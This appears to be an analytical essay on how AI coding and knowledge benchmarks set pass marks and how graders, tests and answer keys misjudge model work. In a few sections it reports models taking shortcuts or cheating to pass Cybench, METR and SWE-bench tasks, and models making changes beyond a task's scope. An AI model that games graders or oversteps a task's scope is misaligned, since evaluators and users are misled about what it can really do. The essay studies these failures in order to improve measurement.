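| Classical | The harness adds test files to the project and runs them | All the tests pass |
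| Command | The harness runs a command, such as the project's build or style check | The command finishes without an error |
| Reverse-classical | The harness runs the agent's own tests on the original, unfixed code | Those tests fail |
| Adaptive | A language model adjusts the tests to fit the agent's solution, then the harness runs them | The adjusted tests pass |
| Scope | The harness checks which files changed and by how much | The change stays within set limits |
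| Prompt | A language model reviews the patch against a written instruction | The model's score reaches a threshold |

The reverse-classical check catches an agent's tests that pass on code that still has the bug they are supposed to detect. The adaptive check guards against failing a good solution because it names a function or words an error message differently.

A scope check can list files that the agent may touch, must not touch or must delete. It can cap the number of changed lines, the net growth in lines or the number of files. It can also have a language model judge whether a change stayed inside a particular part of a file, such as one function.

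The maintainer also labels each criterion as blocking or non-blocking. A blocking criterion is one that would stop a maintainer from merging the patch. Most concern correctness, but some concern speed or scope. Non-blocking criteria cover things like style and readability. With *k* blocking criteria, the score for one patch is

score = (b₁ × b₂ × … × b_k) × (weight of the criteria it meets / total weight)

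Each *b* is 1 if the patch meets that blocking criterion and 0 if it doesn't, so a single failure brings the whole score to zero. A patch that meets criteria carrying 60% of the total weight, including every blocking criterion, scores 60%. If another patch fails only one blocking criterion, which carries 5% of the weight, it scores zero, where a plain weighted average would have given it 95%.

Rules like these can change a score substantially even when the model stays the same. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks when FrontierCode launched. It scored 46.5% on version 1.1, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes one change in that version, which is that a run now scores zero if the agent consulted a source containing the solution, but not if it used the internet fairly. It's unclear how much of the 12-point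 rise came from this change, other revisions or different settings.

### The LOG_WARNING task

One of Cognition's examples shows how much can depend on a single label. The task comes from jsonschema, a C++ project that prints warnings in many places. The agent has to write a helper function, LOG_WARNING, that adds the prefix "warning:" and sends the message to standard error, the channel programs use for errors and warnings. The agent then has to use the helper for every warning in the project.

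Some of the warnings run over several lines. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the LOG_WARNING helper and wrote the rest directly to standard error. Users would see the same text either way, but one of the blocking criteria requires the whole message to go through the helper, so the patch scores zero.

Lu and colleagues object that the model's code assumes the helper and the direct route send output to the same place. If a developer later redirected warnings to a log file, the first line of each message would go to the file and the rest would still appear on the screen. This is a real flaw, and a careful reviewer might well ask for a correction, but it is doubtful that it deserves a zero. The task description specifies that warnings always go to standard error, so the assumption is safe unless somebody changes the specification, and the repair would take a few minutes.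 If the maintainer had labelled the criterion non-blocking, the patch would have lost only a few points.

One maintainer largely sets the pass mark on a FrontierCode task by deciding which criteria block a merge and how much weight the others carry. Cognition then has those decisions checked in several ways. The maintainer tries to pass with a wrong or incomplete solution, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might, and Cognition's agent Devin looks for further loopholes. The maintainer also writes a valid solution that differs from the reference one, to see whether the criteria are too rigid, and then four more solutions that should score at different points between 0 and 100%. An experienced team leader and a Cognition researcher review the result, and researchers solve a random subset of the tasks themselves.

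This is serious work that tests the pass mark from both sides. Its weakness is that the same maintainer chooses the criteria and writes the solutions that test them. A maintainer who considers mixed logging unacceptable won't submit it as the valid alternative. Maintainers differ in what they accept. In METR's study, reviewers rejected nearly a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged. If a second maintainer independently labeled the blocking criteria, comparing the labels would show how much they depend on the first maintainer's taste.

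Lu and colleagues report a false positive rate 81% lower than that of SWE-Bench Pro, a rival benchmark. They also give 81% as the reduction in all misclassifications, which is a different quantity. Cognition produced both figures.

### What all-or-nothing rules do to a score

When a model must meet every criterion to pass, each added criterion makes passing harder, even if all of them are easy. If a model meets each criterion with probability *p*, and its failures are independent, it meets all *k* of them with probability *p*^*k*. The table compares 10 criteria with 14.

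| Chance of meeting each criterion | Meets all 10 | Meets all 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 4% |
| 90% | 35% | 23% |
| 95% | 60% | 49% |
| 98% | 82% | 75% |
| 99% | 90% | 87% |

A model that meets each criterion 95% of the time fails more often than it passes when it must meet all 14. Small differences between models also grow. Two models that meet individual criteria 95% and 98% of the time are 3 points apart on each criterion and 26 points apart on the full set. Steady improvement can look sudden, since going from 80% to 90% per criterion adds 19 points to the pass rate with 14 criteria, and going from 90% to 99% adds 64. This may partly explain why scores on the Remote Labor Index, where one missing file can make a project fail, stayed near zero for months and then rose sharply.

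Independence is a strong assumption, because a model that misunderstands a task will probably fail several criteria at once. Overlapping failures lower the pass rate less than separate ones. If a model met each of 14 criteria 95% of the time, its pass rate would be 95% if the failures always came together, 49% if they were independent, and 30% if they never came together.

The step from 10 to 14 is close to what Cognition did in FrontierCode 2.0, where tasks have 43% more blocking criteria. Cognition hasn't published the absolute number, but the percentage allows a rough check on why scores fell. If a share *s* of a model's patches met every blocking criterion before, and the new criteria are independent and no harder than the old ones, the share falls to *s*^1.43. Patches that miss a blocking criterion score zero, so for Claude Opus 5.5 to score 54.6% on version 1.1, at least 54.6% of its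 patches must have met all of them. Its score should then have fallen by at most 23% of its old value. It fell by 17%, so the extra criteria could explain the whole drop even if the model did no worse on any single criterion.

On these assumptions, the extra criteria can't account for the full drop in six of the eight models that Cognition compared. They should have lowered Kimi K3's score by at most 30%, for example, but it fell by 60%. The rest of the drop must have come from the larger tasks, or from new criteria that were harder than the old ones.

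Whether a failed patch should score zero depends on what the score is used for. A maintainer can't merge a patch that breaks the build, however readable it is, and good variable names don't make up for a security hole. Partial credit can also mislead. Epoch AI found that models earned 65% of the marks on its staff's tasks without producing work that met its standard. But to someone willing to repair a patch, one that needs a two-minute correction is much more useful than one that takes the wrong approach, and an all-or-nothing rule gives both a zero. FrontierCode's weights don't distinguish between them, because they apply only once a patch has met every blocking criterion. Publishing the share of failed patches that missed exactly one blocking criterion would help readers judge how close the failures were to passing.

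All-or-nothing rules can apply to graders too. For the six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, Anthropic had three language models grade each of Claude Opus 5's proofs and counted a proof as correct only if all three agreed. Requiring unanimity lets fewer bad proofs through but rejects more good ones. If each grader independently passed 20% of the bad proofs and failed 5% of the good ones, the panel would pass fewer than 1% of the bad proofs but fail 14% of the good ones. In this case the panel passed all 24 proofs, so the rule rejected no good ones. Human experts graded one proof for each problem and gave all six full marks.

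### Limits on the size of a change

Maintainers have good reasons to dislike sprawling changes. Somebody has to read every line, unrelated edits can introduce new bugs, and a patch that mixes a fix with a clean-up is hard to undo. The study of 6,724 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified found that coding agents tend to edit more than they need to. A benchmark that only ran tests would still pass such patches.

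A numerical limit is a crude remedy, though. Suppose the reference solution changes 40 lines and the limit is 80. An 81-line patch with careful error handling would fail the size check, even though a 79-line patch with 30 pointless lines would pass. If the check is blocking, the longer patch scores zero, however good it is otherwise. The limit also assumes a particular approach to the problem, and a different valid design may need more code.

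In their launch post, Lu and colleagues don't give the size limits or the threshold that a model grader's score must reach, and they don't report how changing these values affects the scores. Cognition could test this without running a model again, by regrading the existing patches with limits 25% tighter and 25% looser and checking whether the ranking holds. It could also ask maintainers to review patches just inside and just outside a limit. If they accept both kinds equally often, the limit is in the wrong place or shouldn't be there.

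One version of AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares two answers to the same request, estimates which answer the grader would have chosen if both had been the same length. This corrects for the grader's bias toward long answers without failing answers that exceed a limit. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has other kinds of hard cutoff. In one task that Cognition quotes, the agent must write a faster version of part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, and the average speedup must be at least 5,000-fold, so an entry that is 4,900 times faster fails.

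That cutoff is as arbitrary as a line limit, but the prompt discloses it, so the agent can aim for it and measure its own progress. FrontierCode deliberately leaves many of its requirements for the agent to infer, as a new contributor would have to. That is a reasonable test when the surrounding code shows the convention, but an agent can only guess at an exact number of lines.

### More reasoning, lower scores

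Claude Opus 5 has five reasoning-effort settings: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. On FrontierCode 1.1 it scored highest at medium, with 53.4% on the 100 hardest tasks and 63.6% on all 150. Anthropic reports a decline above high, although one would expect more effort to raise the score.

Anthropic's system card attributes the decline to changes outside the scope of the task, which FrontierCode's model grader penalises even when they are improvements. At the upper settings the model tends to make more of these changes, such as reorganising nearby code. When Anthropic added a brief instruction to stay within scope, the model recovered its performance on most of the affected tasks. The published scores come from runs without that instruction.

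Other evidence supports the explanation, which matters because a model's developer has an interest in blaming the grader. Cheng-Yuan Lee, who works on FrontierCode, gave the same account, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 delivers near-Fable 5 performance*. In Lee's example, the model fixed a problem at low effort by changing one character, while at xhigh it made the same fix and also rewrote 34 lines around it. Anthropic's customer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5*, warns that the model can add steps nobody asked for and suggests wording to prevent this. Overthinking is another possible cause, since Anthropic's *Migration guide* cautions that max effort can lead to it on simpler tasks, but the recovery after one added instruction suggests that scope was the main problem.

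The software company Latitude ran a small test that fits this account. It gave Claude Opus 5 a bug to fix, told it to change as little as possible, and didn't let it run any tests. The model solved the bug in none of 13 attempts at low effort, none at medium, one at high, three at xhigh and eight at max. When it failed, it had usually diagnosed the bug correctly but then rewritten a file it should have left alone. With the instruction to limit changes, the model tended to show more restraint at higher effort. But Latitude tested only one bug and didn't run it without the instruction, so the test can't show that the instruction made the difference.

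(Similar names have confused some accounts of the decline. FrontierBench, a successor to Terminal-Bench, also showed a slightly lower score for Claude Opus 5 at max than at xhigh, but Anthropic puts that difference of about one point down to noise. Latitude's article attributes the FrontierBench figures to FrontierCode.)

The decline is weak evidence about the fixed size limits, because Anthropic attributes it to the model grader. It does show that a FrontierCode score partly measures a habit of changing more code than a bug requires. Most maintainers would be right to complain about a 34-line rewrite for a one-character bug. But one sentence in the prompt can change this habit, so it is different from an inability to write mergeable code. A company that already gives its agents such an instruction would learn more from a score obtained with it.

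Other models respond differently to the same effort settings. On the 50 hardest tasks, Critical Insights' *What FrontierCode actually tells* puts Claude Fable 5 at about 11.5% at low effort and 31% at max, while GPT-5.5 stayed at 5 to 6% at every setting. Comparing all models at one setting would therefore favour some over others, and Cognition instead reports each model at its best setting. LLM Reference's *FrontierCode 1.1 Main* shows that this was medium for Claude Opus 5.5, as it was for Opus 5.

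Picking the best of several results inflates the score a little, because the highest average is partly due to luck. If a model were equally good at all five settings and the random error in each average were 2 points, its best result would be about 2.3 points too high on average. Models with fewer settings would gain less. A 2.3-point difference matters when comparing Claude Opus 5.5 with GPT-6 Astra, which were 1.3 points apart on version 1.1, but not when comparing models 20 points apart.

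### METR's time horizon at 50% and at 80%

METR's time horizon has an easily overlooked pass mark, a 50% success rate. METR first estimates how long a skilled person would take on each of its 228 tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs a model on each task several times and fits a curve to the results. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how hard tasks are for people, and that an agent usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would.

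The formula, as METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives it, is

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon, and σ is the same S-shaped curve Epoch AI uses for its index. When *t* equals *h*, the term in brackets is zero and *p* is 50%. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

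To find the horizon at 80%, set *p* to 0.8. The odds of success are then 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1, so β(log h − log t) has to equal log 4. Solving for *t* gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

With a slope of 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. With a slope of 0.86 it is a fifth, and with a slope of 0.6 it is a tenth. If a model has a slope of 0.86 and a 50% horizon of 10 hours, the same runs give it an 80% horizon of two hours and would give it a 99% horizon of about three minutes.

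Whether 50% is a good enough success rate depends on how the work will be used. Someone who can easily check a result and try again might accept it, while someone who sends invoices to customers would not. The advantage of 50% is statistical, because the curve is steepest there and an error in the measured success rate shifts the horizon least. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

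Reliability also varies between tasks of similar length, so the 80% figure doesn't mean 80% reliability on any particular job. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user whose work resembles the tasks it always failed would see a success rate of zero.

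The gap between the two horizons depends partly on the curve that METR chose. Models occasionally fail very short tasks, and the logistic curve has to flatten to fit those failures, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. METR showed this by counting Claude Opus 4.6 as successful on every task under 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and its 80% horizon almost doubled, to just over 2 hours. Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both maximum changes applied to the same model, a tenfold gap between its horizons would shrink to about threefold.

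In METR's comparison, the curve that best predicted results on unseen groups of tasks had the same slope for every model. If that is right, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so moving the pass mark changes every model's figure but not the ranking or the rate of growth. Consistent with this, METR finds that the two horizons have grown at similar rates.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need. Among tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any more difficult for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a model's success rate crosses the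 pass mark in this range, a slightly stricter standard could also greatly shorten its horizon.

Uncertainty about the tasks can matter as much as the threshold. In the expanded task set of January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. METR reported that changing the task set raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered one GPT-4 version's by 57%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so the trend is more reliable than the individual horizons, just as rankings on other benchmarks are more reliable than scores.

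Somebody also has to decide what counts as success on each task. When METR replaced automated tests with maintainers' judgements, Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% horizon fell from 50 minutes to 8, a bigger cut than moving the threshold to 80% would cause at a slope of 0.86. The way cheating is scored can change the result even more. METR couldn't settle on a horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the figure was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those runs out, and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of the three robust.

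METR has warned since May 2026 that it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also describe the capabilities that bear on AI research as increasingly hard to measure in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. A stricter 80% threshold would bring the leading models' horizons back within the measurable range, but those horizons would depend more on short tasks and on the shape of the curve.

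### How exam boards set a pass mark

People who license nurses or certify teachers have set pass marks for decades, and they call the work standard setting. William Angoff, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, described the best-known procedure in 1971. A panel of experts first agrees on what a barely qualified candidate can do. For each question, every panellist then estimates the chance that such a candidate would answer correctly. The pass mark is the sum of the average estimates. If the averages for four questions are 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, the barely qualified candidate should get 2.6 of them right, so the pass mark is 65%.

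Most versions add a second round, in which the panellists compare their estimates, see how real candidates did on each question and how many people would pass, and then revise.

Critics object that the central task is too hard, because people struggle to picture a borderline candidate and struggle even more to estimate that candidate's chance of answering a given question correctly. In 1993 a panel of the US National Academy of Education judged the method fundamentally flawed as a way to set achievement levels on the national school assessment. Researchers have also found that teachers estimate borderline pupils' results inaccurately even when they know the pupils. Defenders reply that trained panels with access to real results reach fairly consistent standards, and that any alternative also depends on judgement. Both sides have a point, since panels can reach consistent standards that are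 still too strict.

For that reason, exam boards can check the panel's pass mark by convening a second panel and seeing whether it arrives at a similar one. They can also use contrasting groups. Experts who know the candidates' work first sort the candidates into competent and not yet competent, and the board then checks whether the pass mark separates the two groups.

FrontierCode does some of this. Experts in the relevant project set the standard and write down their reasons, and FrontierCode uses four solutions of graded quality to check that better work gets a higher score. But Lu and colleagues describe one author per task, with reviewers who see that author's criteria, whereas an Angoff panel would start from several independent judgements. FrontierCode also has no equivalent of the Angoff method's barely qualified candidate. It would be useful to ask, as an Angoff panel would, how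 often an acceptable but unremarkable contributor would meet each blocking criterion. If the answer were 95% for each of 14 criteria, the maintainer would see that such a contributor fails about half the time, which is probably not what anyone intended when labelling the criteria one by one.

METR's maintainer study came closer to a contrasting-groups check, because it included human patches that the projects had already merged. The mathematical olympiad instead sets its medal cutoffs after the contest so that only about one contestant in twelve wins gold. The 2026 gold cutoff of 29 points out of 42 therefore shows how Claude Opus 5's 42 compares with strong students' scores, but not how much mathematical ability is enough for any particular purpose.

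Cognition could run a fuller check than METR did, because open-source projects keep a record of the changes they merged and the ones they rejected. Grading a sample of each would show whether FrontierCode's pass mark separates them. The merged changes would be especially informative because the reference solution differs from the one the project merged in 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, up from 60% in the first version. Some differ because a task combines several pull requests or because an audit found a fault in the merged code. But if many of the merged changes scored zero, Cognition would be holding models to a standard that the projects don't apply to their own contributors.

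## How often do tests and answer keys grade work wrongly?

A sensible pass mark is of little use if the grader applies it wrongly. Automated tests, answer keys and the programs that extract answers from a model's text normally give the same output the same verdict, which makes them seem safe but also means they can repeat the same mistake on every run.

### How grading errors change a score

Let *t* be the share of tasks that a model really does properly. Let *g* be the share of good work that the grader passes, and *b* the share of bad work that it passes. Then

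observed pass rate = *t* × *g* + (1 − *t*) × *b*

The first part is the good work that passes, and the second is the bad work that passes, or false positives. The table uses an invented grader that passes 90% of good work and 15% of bad work.

| True pass rate | Points from good work | Points from bad work | Observed pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 15 | 15% |
| 20% | 18 | 12 | 30% |
| 40% | 36 | 9 | 45% |
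| 60% | 54 | 6 | 60% |
| 80% | 72 | 3 | 75% |
| 100% | 90 | 0 | 90% |

A model that truly succeeds on 40% of tasks scores 45%. One that succeeds on 60% scores 60%, but only because the six points it gains from false positives cancel the six it loses to false negatives. Scores are too high for models below that level and too low for models above it. Grading errors also make the gaps between models look smaller, because each extra point of true success adds only *g* − *b*, or 0.75 points, to the score. A 20-point gap therefore looks like 15.

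False negatives lower scores more as models improve. With this grader, a model with a true rate of 10% loses one percentage point to them, and a model with a true rate of 90% loses nine.

If *g* and *b* are the same for every model, and *g* is larger than *b*, the ranking stays correct. The ranking can be wrong when either rate differs between models. Suppose model A really succeeds on 60% of tasks and model B on 55%. The grader in the table would give them 60% and about 56%. If A writes its answers in an unusual format and the grader passes only 80% of its good work, A drops to 54% and falls behind B. B would also overtake A if the grader passed 25% of B's bad work, which would raise B's score to 61%.

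An evaluator who has measured both rates can solve the formula for *t* and correct the score. Measuring them means running the grader on work whose quality is already known.

### Broken fixes that pass the tests

SWE-bench Verified runs only the test files that a project's developers changed when they made their own fix, so a patch that breaks something elsewhere can still pass. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran every available test on the passing patches from three coding tools. They disregarded failures that concerned only coding conventions and discarded tests that gave inconsistent results on the developers' fix.

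| Tool | Reported score | Passing patches that failed the full tests | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 62.2% | 26 of 311 (8.4%) | 57.0% |
| LearnByInteract | 60.2% | 23 of 301 (7.6%) | 55.6% |
| OpenHands | 53.0% | 19 of 265 (7.2%) | 49.2% |

The scores were about 4.5 points too high on average, though the three tools kept their order.

Even a full set of tests misses some faults, so Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff, which uses a language model to write new tests that expose differences in behaviour between an AI patch and the human one. It found differences in 29.6% of the passing patches. Excluding them all would cut LearnByInteract's lead over OpenHands from 7.2 points to 2.2, but that would be too harsh, because a patch can behave differently from the human fix and still be right.

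Wang and colleagues examined 77 of these patches by hand and judged 22 certainly incorrect and 4 correct. They couldn't settle the other 51. From this they estimated that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong, which inflated the scores by about 6 points. The real figure could be much higher, depending on how many of the 51 were wrong.

Half of the 22 incorrect patches fixed the reported problem but broke something else. In one case, a mathematics library was rejecting ordinary points because it misclassified their coordinates as imaginary numbers. The AI patch removed the error by turning off the check in the affected mode, so the library also accepted coordinates that really were imaginary.

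The three tools scored 58.5% on average, and about 6.4 points of that came from bad patches. If the 41.5% of patches that failed were all bad too, then 47.9% of patches were bad and the tests passed about 13% of them, which is a rough value for *b*. METR's maintainers rejected far more of the passing patches they reviewed than these estimates count as bad, partly for poor code quality.

### Good fixes that fail the tests

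Some of the patches that failed SWE-bench Verified's tests were probably correct. OpenAI, which had assembled the benchmark in 2024, later audited 138 of its 500 problems, choosing those that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of the audited problems.

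In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix. The tests for one problem in pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called get_annotation, which the problem description never mentions. A working solution that gives the function another name fails immediately.

In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that nobody had asked for. One problem came from a pull request that fixed three issues. The description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

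The 59.4% isn't an error rate for the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that a strong model had trouble with. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500. OpenAI didn't audit the other 362, but o3 solved those consistently, so their tests can't be impossible to satisfy. (They could still be too lenient.)

A model that solved every sound problem and none of the 82 faulty ones would score 83.6%. When OpenAI published the audit, the best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so by this estimate models had only 2.7 points left to gain.

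But models passed some of the faulty problems, which worried OpenAI more. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one require a parameter called edit_only, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it knew the parameter from the project's release history.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the benchmark's problems, with up to 15 turns per problem. For some problems, all three models could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the description. Faulty tests make this contamination worse, because if a test requires a name that appears only in the original fix, having seen the fix helps more than being able to solve the problem.

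OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended that other developers do the same. OpenAI wasn't neutral, since the 80.9% score belonged to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, but the evidence also counted against OpenAI's own models. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

Later scores fit OpenAI's account. In Vals AI's results, Claude Opus 5 passed about 440 of the 455 problems that take a person less than an hour. By OpenAI's count, at most 418 of the full set of 500 problems are sound, so the model must have passed at least 20 faulty ones. It may have remembered the missing details or guessed them from the project's conventions, or OpenAI's reviewers may have judged some of the tests too harshly.

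OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but an independent audit in May 2026 found a 32% error rate in its grading programs, according to *How Code is Evaluated in Benchmarks*, a blog post by pakodas. That figure alone doesn't show whether the scores are too high or too low.

### Wrong answers in the key

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions that specialists in many subjects wrote to test language models. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, say each question has a known solution that is unambiguous and easy to verify. But few people in the world can answer any given question, so the answers are hard to check, and audits have found many faults.

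The largest audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered all 2,500 questions. Outside experts checked each question and its answer, several language models attempted it eight times, and the team's own experts made the decision. The team accepted 668 questions as released (27%), repaired 1,143 (46%) and marked 689 as uncertain (28%).

The share of wrong answers may be lower than 73%, because a repair could change the question's wording or the worked solution rather than the answer, and an uncertain question may turn out to be sound.

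The effect on scores is a better guide to how many questions were faulty. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the corrected exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer was wrong. If the whole gain came from those questions, they made up roughly a quarter of the exam. Zhai and colleagues also cite a July 2025 audit by FutureHouse, a research organisation, which found that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong.

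The gain may be slightly overstated. The models' answers helped identify faulty questions, and models could also suggest repairs, so some corrections may have favoured the answers models tend to give. Two independent teams of experts proposed repairs for each flawed question and another group chose between them, which limits this risk. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which develops language models.

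On an exam with open answers, a wrong key mostly lowers *g*. A model rarely gains from one, because it would have to match the key's wrong answer. (A model that does this repeatedly has probably seen the key.) If 20% of the keys were wrong, a model that could answer 10% of the questions would lose about 2 points, and one that could answer 80% would lose about 16. Wrong keys therefore matter more now than they did when models failed nearly every question.

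In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models from many developers, replaced the exam in its index with HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. The company gives each model one attempt without tools, and a language model then checks the answer against the key.

Scores on the two versions can't show how much the refinement helped, because the selection of questions changed along with their quality. Artificial Analysis ran the original exam on 2,158 text-only questions, whereas HLE-Diamond includes questions with images. A model's score could therefore change even if every answer key in the original had been right. A direct test would compare the same models on the same questions, using the old answer keys and then the new ones.

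Older benchmarks contain wrong answer keys too. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a study in which Liang Yue and Eric Vance gave 5,406 MMLU questions to four models each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They investigated 69 questions on which the models' answers matched each other but not the key, and found that the key was wrong in 63. At least 1.2% of the questions therefore had wrong keys, and the share could be higher because the method misses a wrong key if even a few models match it.

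Models' disagreement with an answer key isn't always good evidence that the key is wrong. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* and flagged 1,140 questions on which most of their ten models disagreed with the key. An automated checker that searched for evidence finished checking 998 of them, confirming an error in 24% and finding the key right in 65%. Several of the ten models were small, and a majority of weak models can easily share a mistake.

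### Getting the answer out of the text

Even when the answer key is correct, the grading program has to find the model's answer before comparing it with the key. It may look for a letter on the last line, or require the whole output to match. An answer in a slightly different form then counts as wrong, as happened when Claude Opus 4.5 answered 96.12 to a question on CORE-Bench.

Berriche and colleagues looked for such problems in their eight benchmarks, which contain 48,662 questions. On one of them, RedSage-Bench, the same outputs from the cybersecurity model Primus-Merged scored 0.3% when the whole output had to match the answer and 80.0% when only the beginning had to match. RedSage-Bench reports both measures but does not specify which one is official.

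How a benchmark treats unreadable answers can matter even more. One task in CTI-Bench, another of the eight, leaves them out of the score. The program could read only two of the 1,000 answers from Gemma-4, an open model from Google. Both were right, so the model scored 100%. With all 1,000 answers counted, it scored 0.2%. With a better procedure for prompting the model and reading its output, it scored 70.9%, so both earlier figures were useless.

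Some scores are wrong because the grading program never receives the model's answers. SecEval limits answers to five tokens, but the service that Berriche and colleagues used to run GPT-5.4 doesn't accept a limit below 16. Every request returned an error message, which the grader searched for answer letters. It found a few that happened to be right and gave the model 0.3%. With the limit raised to 16, the model scored 81.4%.

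These are the extreme cases. Among the eight models whose scores changed with the extraction rule on RedSage-Bench, the median difference was only 1.3 points. Because the rule barely affects most models but drastically changes the scores of a few, it can reverse a ranking.

Berriche and colleagues therefore reran all ten models under a common set of rules, without changing the questions or the answer keys. Nine moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. The correlation between the old and new rankings was between 0.42 and 0.73 on six benchmarks, close to zero on SecEval, and −0.47 on MMLU-CS, a set of 100 computer-security questions. All four specialised cybersecurity models fell three to seven places on MMLU-CS, so a buyer who chose one because of its original ranking could have made a bad choice.

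The new rankings aren't necessarily correct. The common rules changed the prompts and settings as well as the extraction, and they used a language model to read the answers, which introduces its own errors. Berriche and colleagues describe their software as a diagnostic tool and accept that other rules would be defensible. Their results show that rankings on these benchmarks depend heavily on the rules, but they don't establish how often the same problem occurs in other fields.

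Many of these faults are easy to spot. A score of 0.3% on multiple-choice questions is far below what a model would get by guessing, so the most likely explanation is a broken procedure. Publishing the share of unreadable answers next to each score would expose most of the other faults.

### Passing without doing the work

A grader can also apply its rule correctly and still pass a model that didn't do the intended work. Dreadnode, a security company, audited 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 challenges from Cybench, a benchmark of computer-security skills. LayerLens' *The Setup Shapes the Score* reports that the models passed 41.5% of the time, but 37.1% of those passes involved a shortcut. The pass rate was 26.1% when only proper solutions were counted.

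If the shortcuts count as bad work, the grader passed about 21% of the bad work (15.4 points out of 73.9). The models' true ability may be higher than 26.1%, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to solve the challenge properly. To find out, the evaluator would have to remove the shortcut and rerun the challenge. Dreadnode also tried telling the models not to cheat, which helped with most of them but backfired with four.

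The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found similar behaviour by both OpenAI and Anthropic models on other benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified. The problem therefore isn't limited to Cybench or to one developer, but we can't tell from individual cases how common it is. LayerLens, which reports both sets of findings, advises reading the records of such runs and sells software for inspecting them. Its advice is self-interested but sound, because the final score doesn't distinguish a pass by shortcut from any other pass.

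### What repair achieves

OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified to fix problems with the original SWE-bench. It had three experts review each of 1,699 problems from the original and kept 500. About one in six of those still had serious faults, which OpenAI found only after stronger models had solved most of the others. A reviewer who reads a test may not notice that it rejects a valid solution until somebody submits one.

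Fixing benchmarks doesn't always change their results much. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) updated several of the benchmarks in its index and made their grading more robust. Scores rose slightly, and the ranking of models stayed largely the same.

ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, has had a more thorough overhaul. It gives an agent a program that it can run but not read, and the program's user documentation. The agent has to write new code that behaves the same way. Another AI agent wrote the tests. Each test had to pass on the original program and fail on a dummy program, which removes tests that reject or accept everything.

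These two checks don't catch duplicate tests. If 20 of 100 tests covered the same feature, an agent that got that feature wrong would lose 20% of the marks for one mistake.

Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* presents 50 new tasks built on the same idea with more checks. Five different models write tests for each program in up to 15 separate runs. Software then discards tests with unstable results, and a further step removes duplicates. Some AI agents look for faults in the task, others repair them, and a third group tries to pass without doing the work. People step in when repeated repairs fail, and they make the final decisions.

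The original program serves as the answer key, so the key is unlikely to be wrong. It is less certain that the tests reject a rebuilt program that is subtly wrong, since tests that fail a dummy program can still miss a real fault. Vetto's agents that try to cheat are a tougher check, but they mainly look for ways to exploit the grader, and honest attempts can contain mistakes that these agents would not think to try. This account also comes from the maker itself. Better evidence would come from having people judge a sample of rebuilt programs and comparing their verdicts with the test results.

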